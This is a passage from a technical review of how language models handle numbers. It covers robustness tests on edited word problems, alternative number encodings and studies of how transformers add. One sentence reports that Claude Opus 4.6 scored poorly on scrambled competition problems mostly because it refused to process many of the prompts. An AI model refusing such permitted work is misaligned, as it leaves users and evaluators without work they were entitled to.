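| Edit | T5, ordinary training | T5, trained on edited problems | Graph2Tree, ordinary training | Graph2Tree, trained on edited problems |
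| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 54.1 | 59.0 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| Type | 61.5 | 60.7 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 58.2 | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| Distribution | 58.2 | 52.5 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| Verbosity | 28.7 | 56.6 | 34.7 | 69.7 |
| Extra | 45.1 | 74.6 | 13.9 | 50.8 |
| Logic | 45.1 | – | 46.7 | – |
| Order | 67.2 | 68.9 | 61.5 | 60.7 |

The paper's main result is that Graph2Tree's share of exactly correct equations fell 53.83 points on Extra, from 66.94% to 13.11%. Its share of correct answers fell by about the same amount. After training on edited problems, the share of correct equations was still 20.22 points below the original.

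For some other edits, the result depends on the measure. T5 lost 34.4 points on Order when the researchers scored equations but only 5.7 when they scored answers, presumably because an equation such as 4 + 12 counted as wrong where the recorded one was 12 + 4. The smaller differences in the table mean little because the test set has only 122 problems. At an accuracy of 70%, chance alone can shift a score by about eight points either way.

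Training on edited problems helped most with the Verbosity and Extra edits, which require the solver to ignore a number. Perhaps the solvers had seen few irrelevant numbers before, as the inoculation method would suggest. But the training and test problems had the same kind of edit, and a rule such as "skip any number after 'not'" would be enough to handle the Verbosity edits.

Scores fell less on the 5,283 DROP questions with numeric answers, a much larger test set. When the numbers were written as words, BART, an encoder-decoder model, fell from 50.36% to 35.62% according to the results tables, a loss of nearly 15 points, though the abstract lists it as 13.80. Training on edited passages brought BART back to 48.52% and T5 back to its original score. The same training barely helped when an unrelated sentence was added to the DROP passages, raising T5 only from 37.6% to 38.1%.

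### Why hidden numbers look robust

Graph2Tree did not lose accuracy on Type or Noise because it never receives the numbers. A preprocessing step replaces each number with a placeholder, and a program puts the originals back into the finished equation. Using placeholders with GPT-2 raised its score on unedited problems from 45.1% to 57.4%, and changing the numbers' values no longer had any effect. But when an unrelated sentence was added, GPT-2 scored 11.5% with placeholders and 16.4% with the actual numbers.

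Like NAQANet on comparison questions, a system that replaces numbers with placeholders can pass a test that changes only the numbers, because it never uses their values. It also cannot detect when a number is implausible for the thing described, which might have helped it discard the extra number.

The researchers also had T5, BART and GPT-2 write the answer after the equation, without a program to evaluate it. The models did not calculate reliably. T5 got 2.5% of the answers right, compared with 73.0% when a program did the arithmetic. BART got 9.0%, compared with 73.0%, and GPT-2 got 6.6%, compared with 45.1%.

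### GSM-Symbolic

Later language models write out a solution step by step and do the arithmetic themselves. Changing a number in a problem therefore tests their calculation as well as their choice of operation. The usual test is GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school math problems that need only the four basic operations.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with variable names and numbers. Each template has conditions, for example that a division must come out whole. They generated 50 versions of each, which gave 50 test sets of 100 problems, and ran 25 models on them with eight solved examples in the prompt. They reviewed by hand every problem that fewer than two models had solved. The table gives a selection of the scores, in per cent:

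| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
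| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers lowered the scores of most of the small models and made no difference to GPT-4o. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they did on average on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some original problems may have been in the models' training data. If so, the scores on the originals were inflated, which accounts for part of the drop.

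They also stress that a model's score varies from one set of 100 to another, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. But sets of 100 problems vary by chance. If Gemma 2 had a 79.1% chance of solving each problem independently, the standard deviation across sets would be

√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) ≈ 4.1 points

The observed standard deviation was 3.0, and 50 draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation typically span about 13 points. A model that either always solved or always failed a given template would show no variation, so names and numbers did affect which problems Gemma solved. One would expect this from a model that makes occasional slips, even if it isn't matching memorised solutions.

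The original score has the same problem, since it comes from a single set of 100 questions. In a 2025 critique, Ivanova and colleagues argued for a statistical test that accounts for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drops they reported are not significant under that test, but they stand by their own assumptions.

### Longer and irrelevant clauses

The added clauses changed the problems and also made them harder. In one template, a call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs 6 + 25 = $31. One added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the hour costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. A second gives a 25% discount on any bill over $10, which reduces the total to $18. One would expect people to score lower on the longer versions too.

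Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy falls faster and faster as clauses are added, and that this is consistent with pattern matching. The small models' accuracy does fall this way, but o1-preview scored about the same with two added clauses as with none, so the weakness was not inherent to language models, even in 2024.

The last column of the table is better evidence, because the clause added to each problem is irrelevant to the calculation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a little smaller than usual. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model lost accuracy, including o1-preview. Giving Llama 3 8B eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause did not help.

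The models made much the same mistake here as Graph2Tree and T5 did when they used Frank's $16. But Frank's money has nothing to do with the shirts in the problem, while a reader may wonder why the text mentions the small kiwis at all, since the facts in school problems are usually there to be used. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on these problems, so it's unclear how much of the drop in accuracy a careful child would also show. In some items, though, the extra fact is fairly clearly irrelevant. One asks what Liam should pay now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took off the 10%.

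### Numeric remapping

GSM-Symbolic needed hand-written templates. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the process with GPT-OSS, a 120-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. It works on one problem at a time:

1. GPT-OSS turns the problem into a formula with named variables, and a program checks that the formula gives the recorded answer.
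2. GPT-OSS lists which numbers may change and under what limits, and then proposes new values.
3. A program puts the new values into the formula to get the new answer.
4. GPT-OSS lists the exact phrases that have to change, and a program replaces them.
5. Further automatic checks discard problems whose text doesn't seem to match the new answer.

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. The altered version changes 48 to 30 and "half as many" to "a fifth as many", so the total becomes 30 + 30/5 = 36. The researchers kept the numbers small to test reasoning rather than the handling of long numbers.

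They altered only problems that GPT-OSS had solved in their original form. They then gave the altered problems to GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 (70B) and Google's Gemma 4 (31B). The table compares each model's accuracy on all the original problems with its accuracy on the altered ones, in per cent:

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, altered | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, altered | MultiArith, original | MultiArith, altered |
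| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS | 94.25 | 87.84 | 95.94 | 98.81 | 98.83 | 100.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.95 | 80.60 | 88.43 | 96.62 | 95.67 | 98.25 |
| Gemma 4 | 81.35 | 74.18 | 94.47 | 98.25 | 97.83 | 98.42 |

Barker and colleagues report that accuracy on altered GSM8K problems fell by 12.16 points for GPT-OSS, 19.40 for DeepSeek-R1 and 25.82 for Gemma 4. They measure these drops from 100%, because they altered only problems that GPT-OSS had solved. On MAWPS and MultiArith, a collection of short multi-step problems, accuracy fell by between 0 and 3.38 points.

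### How much of the drop is real

A drop is almost certain to appear when a model is tested only on problems it has already solved, because its starting score is 100%. If GPT-OSS's mistakes on GSM8K fell on problems at random, it would get only about 94% of its solved problems right on a second try, even with nothing changed. This selection would then account for about half of its 12-point drop. If it always failed on the same problems, the selection would explain none of the drop. Its real loss is therefore between about 6 and 12 points.

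For the other two models, 100% is the wrong starting point, because the problems were not limited to ones they had solved. Their original accuracy on the problems that GPT-OSS solved can be given as a range. Gemma 4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 GSM8K problems, and GPT-OSS solved 1,885. The two models had at most 1,627 solved problems in common, and at least 1,512 if Gemma solved all 115 that GPT-OSS missed. Gemma's original accuracy on GPT-OSS's solved problems was therefore between 80.2% and 86.3%, and the altered versions lowered it by 6 to 12 points, not 26. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-R1 a loss of 1 to 7 points, not 19.

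These ranges assume that the problems that passed the automatic checks were typical. If they were easier than the rest, the models would have done better on the original versions than assumed, and the real losses would be larger. Running all three models on the original versions of those problems would settle this.

On MAWPS and MultiArith, all three models scored higher on the altered problems than on the full original sets. New numbers are very unlikely to have made the problems easier, so the selection must have removed hard or faulty ones. The small drops on these two sets are not evidence of weakness.

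The other worry is that some problems may have been rewritten incorrectly. A problem may mention the same quantity twice, for example by saying that chairs seat two people and later that "the rest each had two people". If only one mention is changed, the text no longer matches the new answer, and a model that reasons correctly is marked wrong. Automatic checks for this error kept only 732 of the 1,885 GSM8K problems, compared with about 95% in the other two sets. GSM8K, the only dataset on which the models did worse, was therefore also the hardest to rewrite.

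GPT-OSS got 89 of the 732 altered problems wrong. If one in twenty of the problems were faulty, those alone could account for about 37 of the errors. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that some faults may remain and that they checked the problems mostly by program. They also note that overlong or unreadable answers may have counted as errors. Having people review the problems that almost no model solved, as in *GSM-Symbolic*, would find many of the faulty ones.

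None of this removes the drop on GSM8K, and selection alone is unlikely to explain GPT-OSS's loss of at least 6 points. But the true drops are probably much smaller than the published ones.

The researchers used 2,000 GSM8K problems, but the test set has only 1,319, so at least 681 must come from the public training portion, which developers may legitimately train on. If a model has trained on them, better performance on the original wording and numbers would be unsurprising. It would show some memorisation, but not that the model can't solve new problems.

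### Same value, different notation

A perturbation can change how a number is written without changing its value. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made such changes to 336 GSM8K problems, for example changing "$5" to "5 dollars", and replaced the characters' names in another 341. They counted a flip whenever a model solved the original problem but failed on the altered version.

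| Model | Flips after new names (%) | Flips after new number format (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 |

These rates are surprisingly high, and Mistral's is hard to explain as a failure of reasoning. A flip rate of 63.1% means that Mistral solved at least 63.1% of the original problems. In tests by Mirzadeh and colleagues, the version just before the one Han and colleagues used solved 39.7% of GSM8K, and the version just after it solved 56.2%. Even if these problems were easier, Mistral must have lost most of its correct answers because "$5" became "5 dollars". A fault in extracting the answers could produce the same pattern, for instance if the model ended with "5 dollars" and the scoring program expected only "5".

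Han and colleagues also counted only the flips from correct to incorrect. An inconsistent model will sometimes fail the original problem and solve the altered one, so its net loss of accuracy is smaller than its flip rate. The results still support the ranking of the two edits, since changing the number format had a larger effect than changing the names in all three small models from 2023 and 2024.

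### The strongest models

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* includes GSM-Symbolic results for models from 2026. GPT-5.4 solved 96.8% of problems with new names and numbers, and 94.3% of those with one added clause. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% and 85.5% on the same two versions, respectively. Gemini 3 scored 78.2% and 56.3% when it reasoned at length, and 26.4% and 10.5% with minimal reasoning.

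Only GPT-5.4's results are easy to believe. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the same templates in 2024, so it would be very odd for much stronger models from Anthropic and Google to score 17 to 19 points lower. It is also odd that Claude did better on the longer problems than on the shorter ones. Differences in answer format, or in how a program read the answers, seem more likely causes than weaker arithmetic. The survey presents the results as evidence that skill with bare numbers doesn't always carry over to text.

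Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, keep the original numbers because, they argue, when a model fails on a problem with new numbers, nobody can tell whether its reasoning or its arithmetic was at fault. They instead scramble the text of problems from AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition for secondary schools, in 13 reversible ways. Some versions reverse the words, and others mix in a second problem or write the text back and forth across a grid. The prompt includes the scrambling rule wherever the model needs it to restore the text.

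GPT-5.4 lost 3 points on average across the 13 versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52, but mostly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts. Some smaller open models lost about as much because they failed to solve the problems, with Nemotron-7B dropping 53 points and Qwen3-30B dropping 47. Qwen3 solved none of the problems in some versions that break words into single characters, which the tokenizer turns into unfamiliar tokens.

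The scrambled versions test whether a model can restore a text before solving the problem, so they reveal little about how it handles numbers. They do show that the strongest models don't depend on the familiar wording of a competition problem. Golikov and colleagues also gave models several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models did worse on that problem than when they solved it alone. The researchers attribute this to the earlier working drawing the model's attention, which could also partly explain why models make more errors on long word problems.

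Later evidence has weakened the broader conclusion that Mirzadeh and colleagues drew in 2024, that language models don't perform genuine logical reasoning. In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of major open problems. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation. OpenAI released an AI proof of it in October, with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse*. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof rests on an entirely new construction, so the system can't have just matched the problem to a stored solution.

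Strong reasoning still doesn't guarantee correct arithmetic on long numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* also tested bare number tasks, such as arithmetic, comparison and conversion between formats. GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer on 76.6% of tasks with numbers of ordinary length and 40.2% of tasks with longer ones. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3 fell from 92.5% to 63.4%. With long reasoning, which took about 21 times as many tokens, it fell only from 86.4% to 85.0%. A model can therefore understand a problem with larger numbers and still get it wrong because it reasoned too briefly.

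## Changing how numbers are written or encoded

If poor representation of numbers causes the failures of BERT and its successors, a better representation should remove them. The cleanest test of this explanation changes only how the numbers are written and keeps the network and the examples the same. Two small repairs had already worked. Padding numbers on the left helped character networks, and training on altered problems helped word-problem solvers. Later researchers rewrote the numbers in the training text, added arithmetic exercises, or replaced the vectors that the network receives for numbers.

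### Scientific notation

*Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* introduced NumBERT, a version of BERT-base retrained on books and Wikipedia with every number rewritten in scientific notation. For example, 314.1, which is 3.141 × 10², became the digits 3141, a new marker token and the exponent 2. The exponent puts the order of magnitude in one place, where the model can connect it with nearby words. The tokenizer still split the remaining digits into pieces.

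They tested NumBERT on objects with a task called scalar probing. A linear probe receives the embedding of a sentence such as "The dog is heavy" and predicts the mass of a dog. Dogs vary in mass, so the probe predicts a distribution over 12 ranges, one for each power of ten. The reference distributions came from noisy automatic counts of quantities in web text. They did the same for lengths and prices.

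They scored the probes in several ways. Accuracy is the share of objects for which the probe gives the correct range the highest probability. Earth mover's distance measures how far probability has to move to turn the predicted distribution into the recorded one, so lower is better. If one probe places all dogs one range too low and another places them five ranges too low, both have an accuracy of 0 on dogs, but the second has five times the earth mover's distance. Each cell gives the scores for lengths, masses and prices, in that order.

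| Embedding | Accuracy (%) | Earth mover's distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (average distribution of all objects) | 24 / 15 / 24 | 0.077 / 0.076 / 0.057 |
| ELMo | 43 / 36 / 37 | 0.055 / 0.061 / 0.051 |
| BERT | 42 / 33 / 33 | 0.056 / 0.062 / 0.054 |
| NumBERT | 40 / 32 / 32 | 0.052 / 0.057 / 0.051 |

BERT's embeddings clearly hold some information about size. NumBERT, which writes numbers in scientific notation, picked the right range slightly less often than BERT, but its distributions were closer to the recorded ones. Whether scientific notation helped therefore depends on the metric. The researchers prefer earth mover's distance because it accounts for the order of the ranges.

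The trained probes did better on other data with NumBERT than with BERT. The better type of probe correctly picked the bigger or heavier of two things, such as a person and a fox, 76% of the time with NumBERT and 71% with BERT. NumBERT's advantage was smaller on Amazon product prices. These gains are modest and come from a single retrained model, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

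### Seven ways to write a sum

In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned a T5 model with 220 million parameters on questions like "What is 52 plus 148?", changing only how the numbers were written. They trained each version on 1,000 additions and counted an answer only if it was exactly right.

| Form | How 832 looks | Accuracy on additions |
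| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary digits | 832 | Poor at two digits, 0 from five digits |
| Spaced digits | 8 3 2 | Falls with length, 0 at 15 digits |
| Digits with underscores | 8_3_2 | Falls with length, 0 at 15 digits |
| Spaced digits, fixed length | 0 8 3 2 | About 20% at 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, fails from 20 |
| Digits with powers of ten | 8 100 3 10 2 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |
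| The same, shortened | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

The results point to two separate obstacles. With ordinary digits, T5's tokenizer splits numbers unevenly, as BERT's does. Spacing the digits removes that problem. The model must still work out whether an 8 means eight hundred or eight million, which requires counting the digits after it, and this gets harder as numbers grow. The last two forms write the place value next to each digit. (In the shortened form, 10e2 marks the hundreds, although a computer would read it as 1,000.)

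More training examples reduced the differences. With ten million additions of numbers up to 30 digits long, nearly every form exceeded 99.9% accuracy, and even ordinary digits reached 97.9%. A model can therefore learn addition from a bad form, but it needs more examples. This matters for a model like BERT because ordinary text contains few worked sums with long numbers.

Pretraining also reduced the number of examples needed. After training on 1,000 examples, pretrained T5 scored 97.6% on 15-digit addition even in base 19, while the same network with random initial weights scored 0 in every base. Sums in base 19 are very rare in text, so memorizing sums during pretraining can't explain the benefit.

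### Sums longer than the training examples

A model that had learned column addition should be able to add numbers of any length. Nogueira and colleagues tested this in T5 models of four sizes, using the shortened power-of-ten form and numbers that were nearly all 60 digits long. The table gives the percentage of additions each model got right.

| Parameters | Trained on up to 60 digits | Trained on up to 50 digits |
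| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 million | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| 220 million | 100.0 | 86.2 |
| 770 million | 99.9 | 44.2 |
| 3 billion | 100.0 | 98.8 |

The largest model seems to have learned the rule, but when the researchers trained it on numbers of up to 15 digits, it got none of the 20-digit sums right. The extrapolation scores also varied by 20 to 40 points depending on which random examples the model was trained on, so single figures such as 98.8% should be read with some caution. More data didn't solve the problem, as the 770-million-parameter model, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, scored between 20% and 50% on 60-digit sums with either 100,000 or ten million training examples.

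In one wrong answer, it wrote the place markers correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38, then skipped to 10e27, leaving out the ten places in between.

Models can also fail on numbers shorter than most of those they were trained on. The researchers trained the 220-million-parameter model on a set in which about 90% of the numbers had 60 digits, then tested it on numbers of 2 to 60 digits, with each length equally common. It scored 1.4%. About 1.7% of the test problems had 60 digits, so the model had apparently learned to add numbers of that length and hardly any other.

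Later work looked for the cause in how models track position. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* attributes much of the trouble to models losing the exact place of a digit in a long number, and gives each digit an extra embedding that encodes its place. Jelassi and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, used embeddings that encode the distance between tokens, and models trained on 5-digit sums could then do 15-digit ones. The same change did not work for multiplication, which required adding 10 to 50 long examples to the training set, so this was not strict extrapolation.

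### GenBERT

In 2020, *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models* made a similar change to BERT. Its model, GenBERT, is BERT-base with an added decoder that writes answers token by token. GenBERT splits all numbers into single digits, and it was trained on two sets of synthetic exercises before being trained on DROP. One set contained a million number problems, such as calculating 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21 or finding the largest of 13.42, 115.5 and 72.76. The other contained 2.5 million questions about machine-written passages. In one passage, a commander recruits 1,949 Polish families and a householder recruits 1,996 Japanese families, and the question is how many more Japanese families there were (47).

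| Model | DROP, all questions (F1) | DROP, numeric answers (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenBERT without the exercises | 49.3 | 42.3 |
| With number exercises | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| With text exercises | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| With both | 72.3 | 75.2 |
| MTMSN with BERT-base | 72.8 | 75.0 |

The model in the first row is the right baseline because it is the same network and can also generate numbers that are not in the passage. The exercises raised GenBERT's score by 23 points, bringing it level with an MTMSN model of the same size, which uses a fixed formula for arithmetic. The gain came mostly from questions with numeric answers, as one would expect if the exercises taught calculation.

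A version of GenBERT that kept BERT's ordinary word pieces did not learn the number exercises at all. The two versions differed only in how they split numbers, so this is the controlled comparison that the 2019 probes lacked. It tests calculation, though, not how well either version represents magnitude. T5's results with ten million examples also suggest that more training might have made up for the poor splitting.

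The gain on DROP probably overstates what GenBERT learned in general. *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) points out that the synthetic text covered the same two subjects as DROP, American football and history, with similar vocabulary and numbers of similar size. On three sets of word problems that GenBERT had not trained on, the exercises raised its accuracy from about 2% to between 22% and 28%, which still left most of the problems unsolved. GenBERT also did much worse on DROP when Kim and colleagues enlarged the numbers.

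Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2023), in *Learning Non-linguistic Skills without Sacrificing Linguistic Proficiency*, tested GenBERT's arithmetic directly, inside and outside the range of its exercises, which went up to 20,000. They compared it with BERT trained on a quarter as many arithmetic problems, and with their own version, Skill-LM. The table gives the percentage of exact answers. (The paper prints the limits of the ranges in conflicting ways, and its examples fit the values used here.)

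| Model | Up to 20,000 | 20,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million | 1 to 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenBERT | 100 | 1.32 | 0.06 | 0 |
| BERT with arithmetic training | 96.63 | 7.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Skill-LM | 98.01 | 19.44 | 0.12 | 0 |

GenBERT splits numbers into single digits, so splitting them into irregular pieces can't explain this collapse. Its mistakes suggest that it had learned part of a digit-by-digit procedure. For 61176.23 − 46741.95, it gave 534.28 instead of 14434.28, getting the last digits right but the leading ones wrong or missing.

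To build Skill-LM, Sharma and colleagues changed BERT's training in two ways. They added a loss term that penalizes answers by their numerical distance from the truth, which BERT's usual loss ignores, and they discouraged changes to the weights that matter most for language. The distance term alone raised accuracy on numbers just outside the training range from 7.20% to 9.66%. Adding the weight restriction raised it to 19.44%.

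They introduced that restriction because training on arithmetic can damage the rest of the model. After arithmetic training alone, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 83.9% to 32.7%, about the same as guessing among its three labels. GenBERT avoided most of this damage by continuing BERT's gap-filling exercise alongside the new exercises.

### One token for the whole number

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, replaced a number's pieces with a single token that carries its value. Their encoding, BitTokens, uses the 64 bits with which computers usually store decimal numbers:

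value = (−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 1023)

The number 72 is 1.125 × 2⁶, so its sign bit is 0, its stored exponent is 1029 and its fraction is 0.125. Each bit sets one coordinate of the number's vector. The model outputs a number by predicting all the bits at once. The format holds about 15 significant digits, which is precise enough for most practical purposes.

These vectors don't place neighbouring numbers close together. In binary, 799 is 1100011111 and 800 is 1100100000, which differ in six bits. But 543 is 1000011111, which differs from 799 in only one bit. Going by these 64 bits alone, 799 is nearer to 543 than to 800, and BitTokens would do badly on many of the nearest-neighbour tests that Naik and colleagues used. The encoding may still suit arithmetic, because the network has direct access to each bit.

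The researchers trained a GPT-2-style model with 117 million parameters from scratch for each of five encodings, on a mixture of web text and number tasks. Two of the encodings were rival single-token designs. FoNE places a number on several circles, and xVal multiplies one fixed vector by the number's value. This table gives the percentage of exact answers, with up to 15 significant digits:

| Encoding | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
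| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-word pieces | 92.6 | 29.0 | 37.9 |
| Single digits | 96.2 | 78.4 | 51.4 |
| xVal | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| FoNE | 76.7 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| BitTokens | 97.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 |

The weaknesses of xVal and FoNE follow partly from their designs. xVal has to scale every number into the range from −5 to 5, which leaves too little precision to tell most of them apart. On FoNE's circles, adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles, but multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues prove that, to multiply, a network would have to recover the digits, multiply them and encode the result again.

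The success of BitTokens depended partly on training with easy multiplication and division problems before hard ones. Without this order, BitTokens got only about 38% of the leading digits right in multiplication, down from 99%, and did worse than single-digit tokens. Their vectors also include the bits of the number's reciprocal, 1/x, which turns division into multiplication. Removing the reciprocal cut the division score from over 99% to 35%, so the encoding program had been doing part of the calculation.

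BitTokens also did poorly on the mean of a short list, getting about 53% of the leading digits right, against 97% for single-digit tokens. The researchers think this is because a model that writes a number digit by digit runs the whole network again for each digit and can refine its answer on the way, while a model using BitTokens has to finish the calculation in one pass. All test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers, so these results don't show whether the encoding helps with numbers outside that range.

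### Adding the value to ordinary tokens

Other designs keep the digits and add a representation of the number's value. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* puts a special token before each number and uses a small network to compute that token's vector from the value. When the model is about to write a number, the value isn't known yet, so the model uses an estimate computed from its internal vector.

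The researchers trained GPT-2 from scratch on about 22 million number problems, with single-digit tokens and inputs of up to seven digits. The extra token raised the share of exact answers from 68.7% to 72.4%. Division improved most, from 46.4% to 64.6%, while addition rose only from 66.0% to 68.2%. On multiplication the model scored 36.7%, well below the 54.5% scored by NumeroLogic, an existing method that writes out how many digits a number has. The value network also takes the number of digits as an input, so some of the gain may come from a number's length rather than its value. The tests did not include inputs longer than the seven digits used in training.

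Both of these methods start from a small, untrained model. Jeon and Hwang (2026), in *ANI*, instead modified existing models, mainly Qwen3-8B, and trained only small added components. They argue that a number needs its value only when it is a quantity. In "Room 505 has a capacity of 10", the 10 is a quantity and 505 is a label. Their method, adaptive numerical injection, changes the vector h of the number's last token, in a middle layer:

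new h = h + α · e

Here e is a FoNE embedding of the whole number, converted to fit the model, and α is a switch that a small network sets to 1 for quantities and 0 for labels. Removing the switch lowered accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, to 8.6%.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 49.28 | 89.84 |
| Ordinary further training | 55.18 | 87.79 |
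| xVal | 58.32 | 90.83 |
| Adaptive numerical injection | 58.76 | 90.14 |

The 9.5-point gain on MATH reported in the abstract includes 5.9 points from ordinary further training on the same data, so the injection itself added 3.6. xVal, which could hardly do addition in the tests of Kreitner and colleagues, did almost as well on MATH and slightly better on GSM8K. Most numbers in such problems are short, which may be why these scores are a poor measure of an encoding's precision. The injection did worse in some other models, adding only 0.6 points on MATH over ordinary training for Qwen3-32B and lowering Mistral-7B's score by 1.6.

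Long numbers gave clearer evidence. On 100 calculations with 12-digit numbers, the original model got none right, while ordinary further training raised the score to 50 and injection raised it to 82. At eight digits, though, injection scored 67 and ordinary training 73. Jeon and Hwang attribute the original model's failure to tokenizers that fragment numbers, but *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* reports that Qwen models split every number into single digits, so irregular pieces can't be the cause. Further training also raised accuracy on six-digit numbers from 6% to 88% without any change in encoding.

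Large models can also compensate for a poor encoding by writing out the steps. Kreitner and colleagues gave their multiplication problems to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. With minimal reasoning, it wrote about 21 tokens per problem and got 14.2% exactly right. With maximum reasoning, it wrote about 8,700 and got 97.8%, although the researchers couldn't rule out that it used a hidden calculator. Their own model, a tiny fraction of the size, also reached 97.8% with two tokens of output. For a single multiplication, a better encoding would mainly save a large model from having to write out the steps.

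## What transformers do when they add

Neither a correct sum nor a number that a probe recovers from a vector shows how a network added, so researchers have traced additions through the layers of transformers and altered the calculation partway through. They studied decoder models such as GPT-J and Llama 3, and small transformers trained on a single task, but not BERT. BERT has the same kinds of components, so it may add in a similar way, but that is a guess.

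Most of these experiments use bare sums such as "47 + 38 =", in which each number, including the answer, is a single token. The model has to answer without writing out any steps. A decoder predicts the next token from the last token's vector, so all the information for the prediction has to reach the vector of the equals sign. Attention heads copy information there from the other tokens. Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes that vector separately from the others. Each of its thousands of neurons responds to some pattern in the vector and adds a fixed vector to it, in proportion to the response.

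### A rough size and an exact last digit

A model can add 47 and 38 without carrying. Suppose one part of it estimates the sum as about 85, accurate to within 4, so the answer lies between 81 and 89. Another part adds only the last digits, and 7 + 8 = 15 ends in 5. The only number from 81 to 89 that ends in 5 is 85.

This method's characteristic error is an answer wrong by exactly 10. If the correct sum is 85 but the estimate is 91, the method gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to the estimate.

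The last digit can come from the repeating cycles in number embeddings. On a cycle of length 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, which puts 47 at 252 degrees and 38 at 288. Together they make 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of 5. The network doesn't have to work out the angles, because a trigonometric identity gives the position of the sum from the coordinates of the two numbers:

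cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

The cosine of the sum of two angles is the product of their cosines minus the product of their sines. On a cycle of 10, this gives (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95) = −1.00 for 47 and 38, which is the cosine of 180 degrees, the angle for a last digit of 5. Cycles of 2 and 5 can together give the same digit. Since 47 is odd and 38 is even, their sum is odd. Their remainders after division by 5 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so the sum is also a multiple of 5, and an odd multiple of 5 ends in 5.

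### Removing the waves

Zhou and colleagues found evidence for this division of labour in GPT-2-XL. They trained the model further on sums of numbers up to 260, in phrasings such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it got 99.74% of new sums right. They read off the model's best answer after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one, and later layers corrected it. A model that looked up stored sums would more likely produce the answer in one step.

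For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the one in layer 45 favoured numbers with the same last digit as 108. To test whether such patterns matter, the researchers treated the scores of all possible answers as a mixture of waves. Slow waves, with periods above about 10, give the rough size of the answer, and fast waves give its remainders. They removed one kind or the other from the output of the attention heads, the MLPs or both. These are the percentages of correct answers:

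| Output changed | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLPs | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

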